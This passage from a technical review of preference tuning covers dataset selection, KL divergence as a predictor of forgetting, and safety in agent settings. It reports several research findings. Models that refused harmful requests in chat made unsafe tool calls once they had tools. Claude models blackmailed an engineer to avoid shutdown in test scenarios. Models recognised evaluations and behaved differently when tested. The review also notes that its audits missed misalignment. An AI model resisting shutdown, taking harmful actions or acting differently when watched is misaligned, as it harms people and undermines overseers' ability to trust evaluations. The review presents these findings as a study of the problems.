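Margins alone don't explain these accuracies. SHP produced the smallest margins but led to higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain more safety comparisons and cover less of what UltraFeedback tests. Connectivity alone doesn't explain them either, since SHP had the highest connectivity but UltraFeedback led to the highest accuracy. UltraFeedback had high connectivity, the largest margins, and the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

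Across the four datasets, accuracy correlates at about 0.08 with margin and 0.64 with connectivity, but four points are too few to establish either relationship. PKU-SafeRLHF had a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. In simulations where Pukdee and colleagues knew the true scores, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Connectivity therefore looks more useful for rejecting an unsuitable dataset than for choosing the best one. It requires sample responses from the target task but no preference labels for them, so an engineer could try it before paying for a new test set.

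### KL divergence and forgotten skills

Tuning can also damage skills that the training data don't cover, as in the company-filings run, where sorting accuracy fell sharply while the chosen reward stayed flat. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence measured on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot on older tasks. Such a predictor would be valuable because nobody can test every skill a language model has.

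In one experiment, researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Six benchmarks measured older abilities, including general knowledge, coding and following instructions. When performance on the new task was similar, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their older abilities, while SFT models lost much more.

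A task with several correct answers shows why reinforcement learning and SFT can differ. Suppose a model has to label a picture of an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. It starts by giving the even labels a total probability of 50%, including 5% for "8". Dropping the odd labels and keeping the even ones in the same proportions would make it perfectly accurate and move it 0.69 nats from its starting point in reverse KL. Always answering "8" would be equally accurate but would move it 3.0 nats. Reinforcement learning favours the smaller move because it reweights answers the model already gives, whereas SFT moves the model towards whatever labels the data contain.

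Shenfeld and colleagues ran this digit task with a small network and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights moved. When they trained the network with SFT on labels designed to minimise KL divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of algorithm didn't matter in itself. In the language-model runs, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

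The forward KL, which averages over the starting model's responses, was the best predictor. Reinforcement-learning runs normally log an estimate of the reverse KL, which did almost as well on the digit task, at 93%.

It is less certain that the result applies to preference tuning. The closest comparison used SimPO on science questions, with correct answers as the chosen responses and another model's incorrect answers as the rejected ones. Like SFT, SimPO led to a larger KL divergence and more forgetting than reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers still retained old skills well, so training on the model's own responses seems to have mattered more than training against bad ones.

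By that reasoning, DPO on a fixed dataset should cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test DPO, human preferences or a learned reward model. At common settings, SimPO pushes responses much further apart than DPO does.

The relationship was also weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the forgetting of other skills across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger KL divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates used just 100 examples, which may have added noise.

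Comparisons between different starting models need even more care. In Lu and colleagues' DPO runs, two copies of a model had nearly the same KL divergence, but one lost a quarter less refusal than the other. A high KL divergence is a good reason to retest old skills, but they need testing even when it is low.

### From chat to agent tasks

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in words may still carry them out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests both in ordinary chat and with access to tools, such as one for making wire transfers. They used a fixed set of rules to identify unsafe tool calls. When given tools, each model made an unsafe call for between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat.

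Chat refusal rates did not reliably predict the size of this gap. Qwen3 14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Llama 3.1 70B refused 76%, but 52% of Qwen's refusals turned into unsafe tool calls, compared with 23% of Llama's. Command R 7B had the lowest such rate, at 10%, partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Unlike the chat prompts, the tool prompts explicitly named the tools, so some of the gap may come from wording.

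Gupta and colleagues found the direction in the models' hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, then measured the strength of this signal when the models had tools. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models. Given one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal between 76% and 86% of the time. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models, and mainly by stopping them from using tools at all.

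Anthropic encountered a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional agent scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chat without tools. They tried different kinds of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4:

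| Extra training data | Harmful actions in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with harmless actions | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with explicit ethical reasoning | 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two datasets gave similar test results, but training on the chats also improved behaviour in a broader audit of other situations. Training on scenarios like those in the tests had not reduced misbehaviour in held-out audits. A falling failure rate on familiar scenarios can therefore mean the model has learned to handle those scenarios and little else.

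Chat data can affect agent behaviour, but the quality of the responses mattered. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Anthropic has reported that single-turn chat training can also improve agent behaviour when it follows an additional stage of training. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons used SFT, so they don't show how well preference pairs would transfer.

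Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts using scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF. The results were worse than when an AI judge removed transcripts with harmful actions. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated for agent scenarios. If so, a rising reward from it would have been doubtful evidence of better behaviour in those scenarios.

### Models that recognise a test

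Testing a model directly in a new setting avoids many of these problems, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. In a September 2026 revision, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Anthropic's system cards describe the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it didn't always express, and that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. The company had already withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. That model's system card, as quoted by Willison (2025), explains that it often recognised these tests, so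 the results might not represent its behaviour in a real situation.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in none when it does. If it recognises 90% of test scenarios but suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, its failure rate is 2% in testing and 18% in use. Reporting results separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion would help, but it would miss unvoiced suspicion. Scoring fixed responses to the same prompts doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities the model assigns them also depend on whether the prompt looks like a test.

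Developers' audits have also missed serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. Evaluation awareness is one possible reason; another is that the checks lacked the right scenarios. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope.
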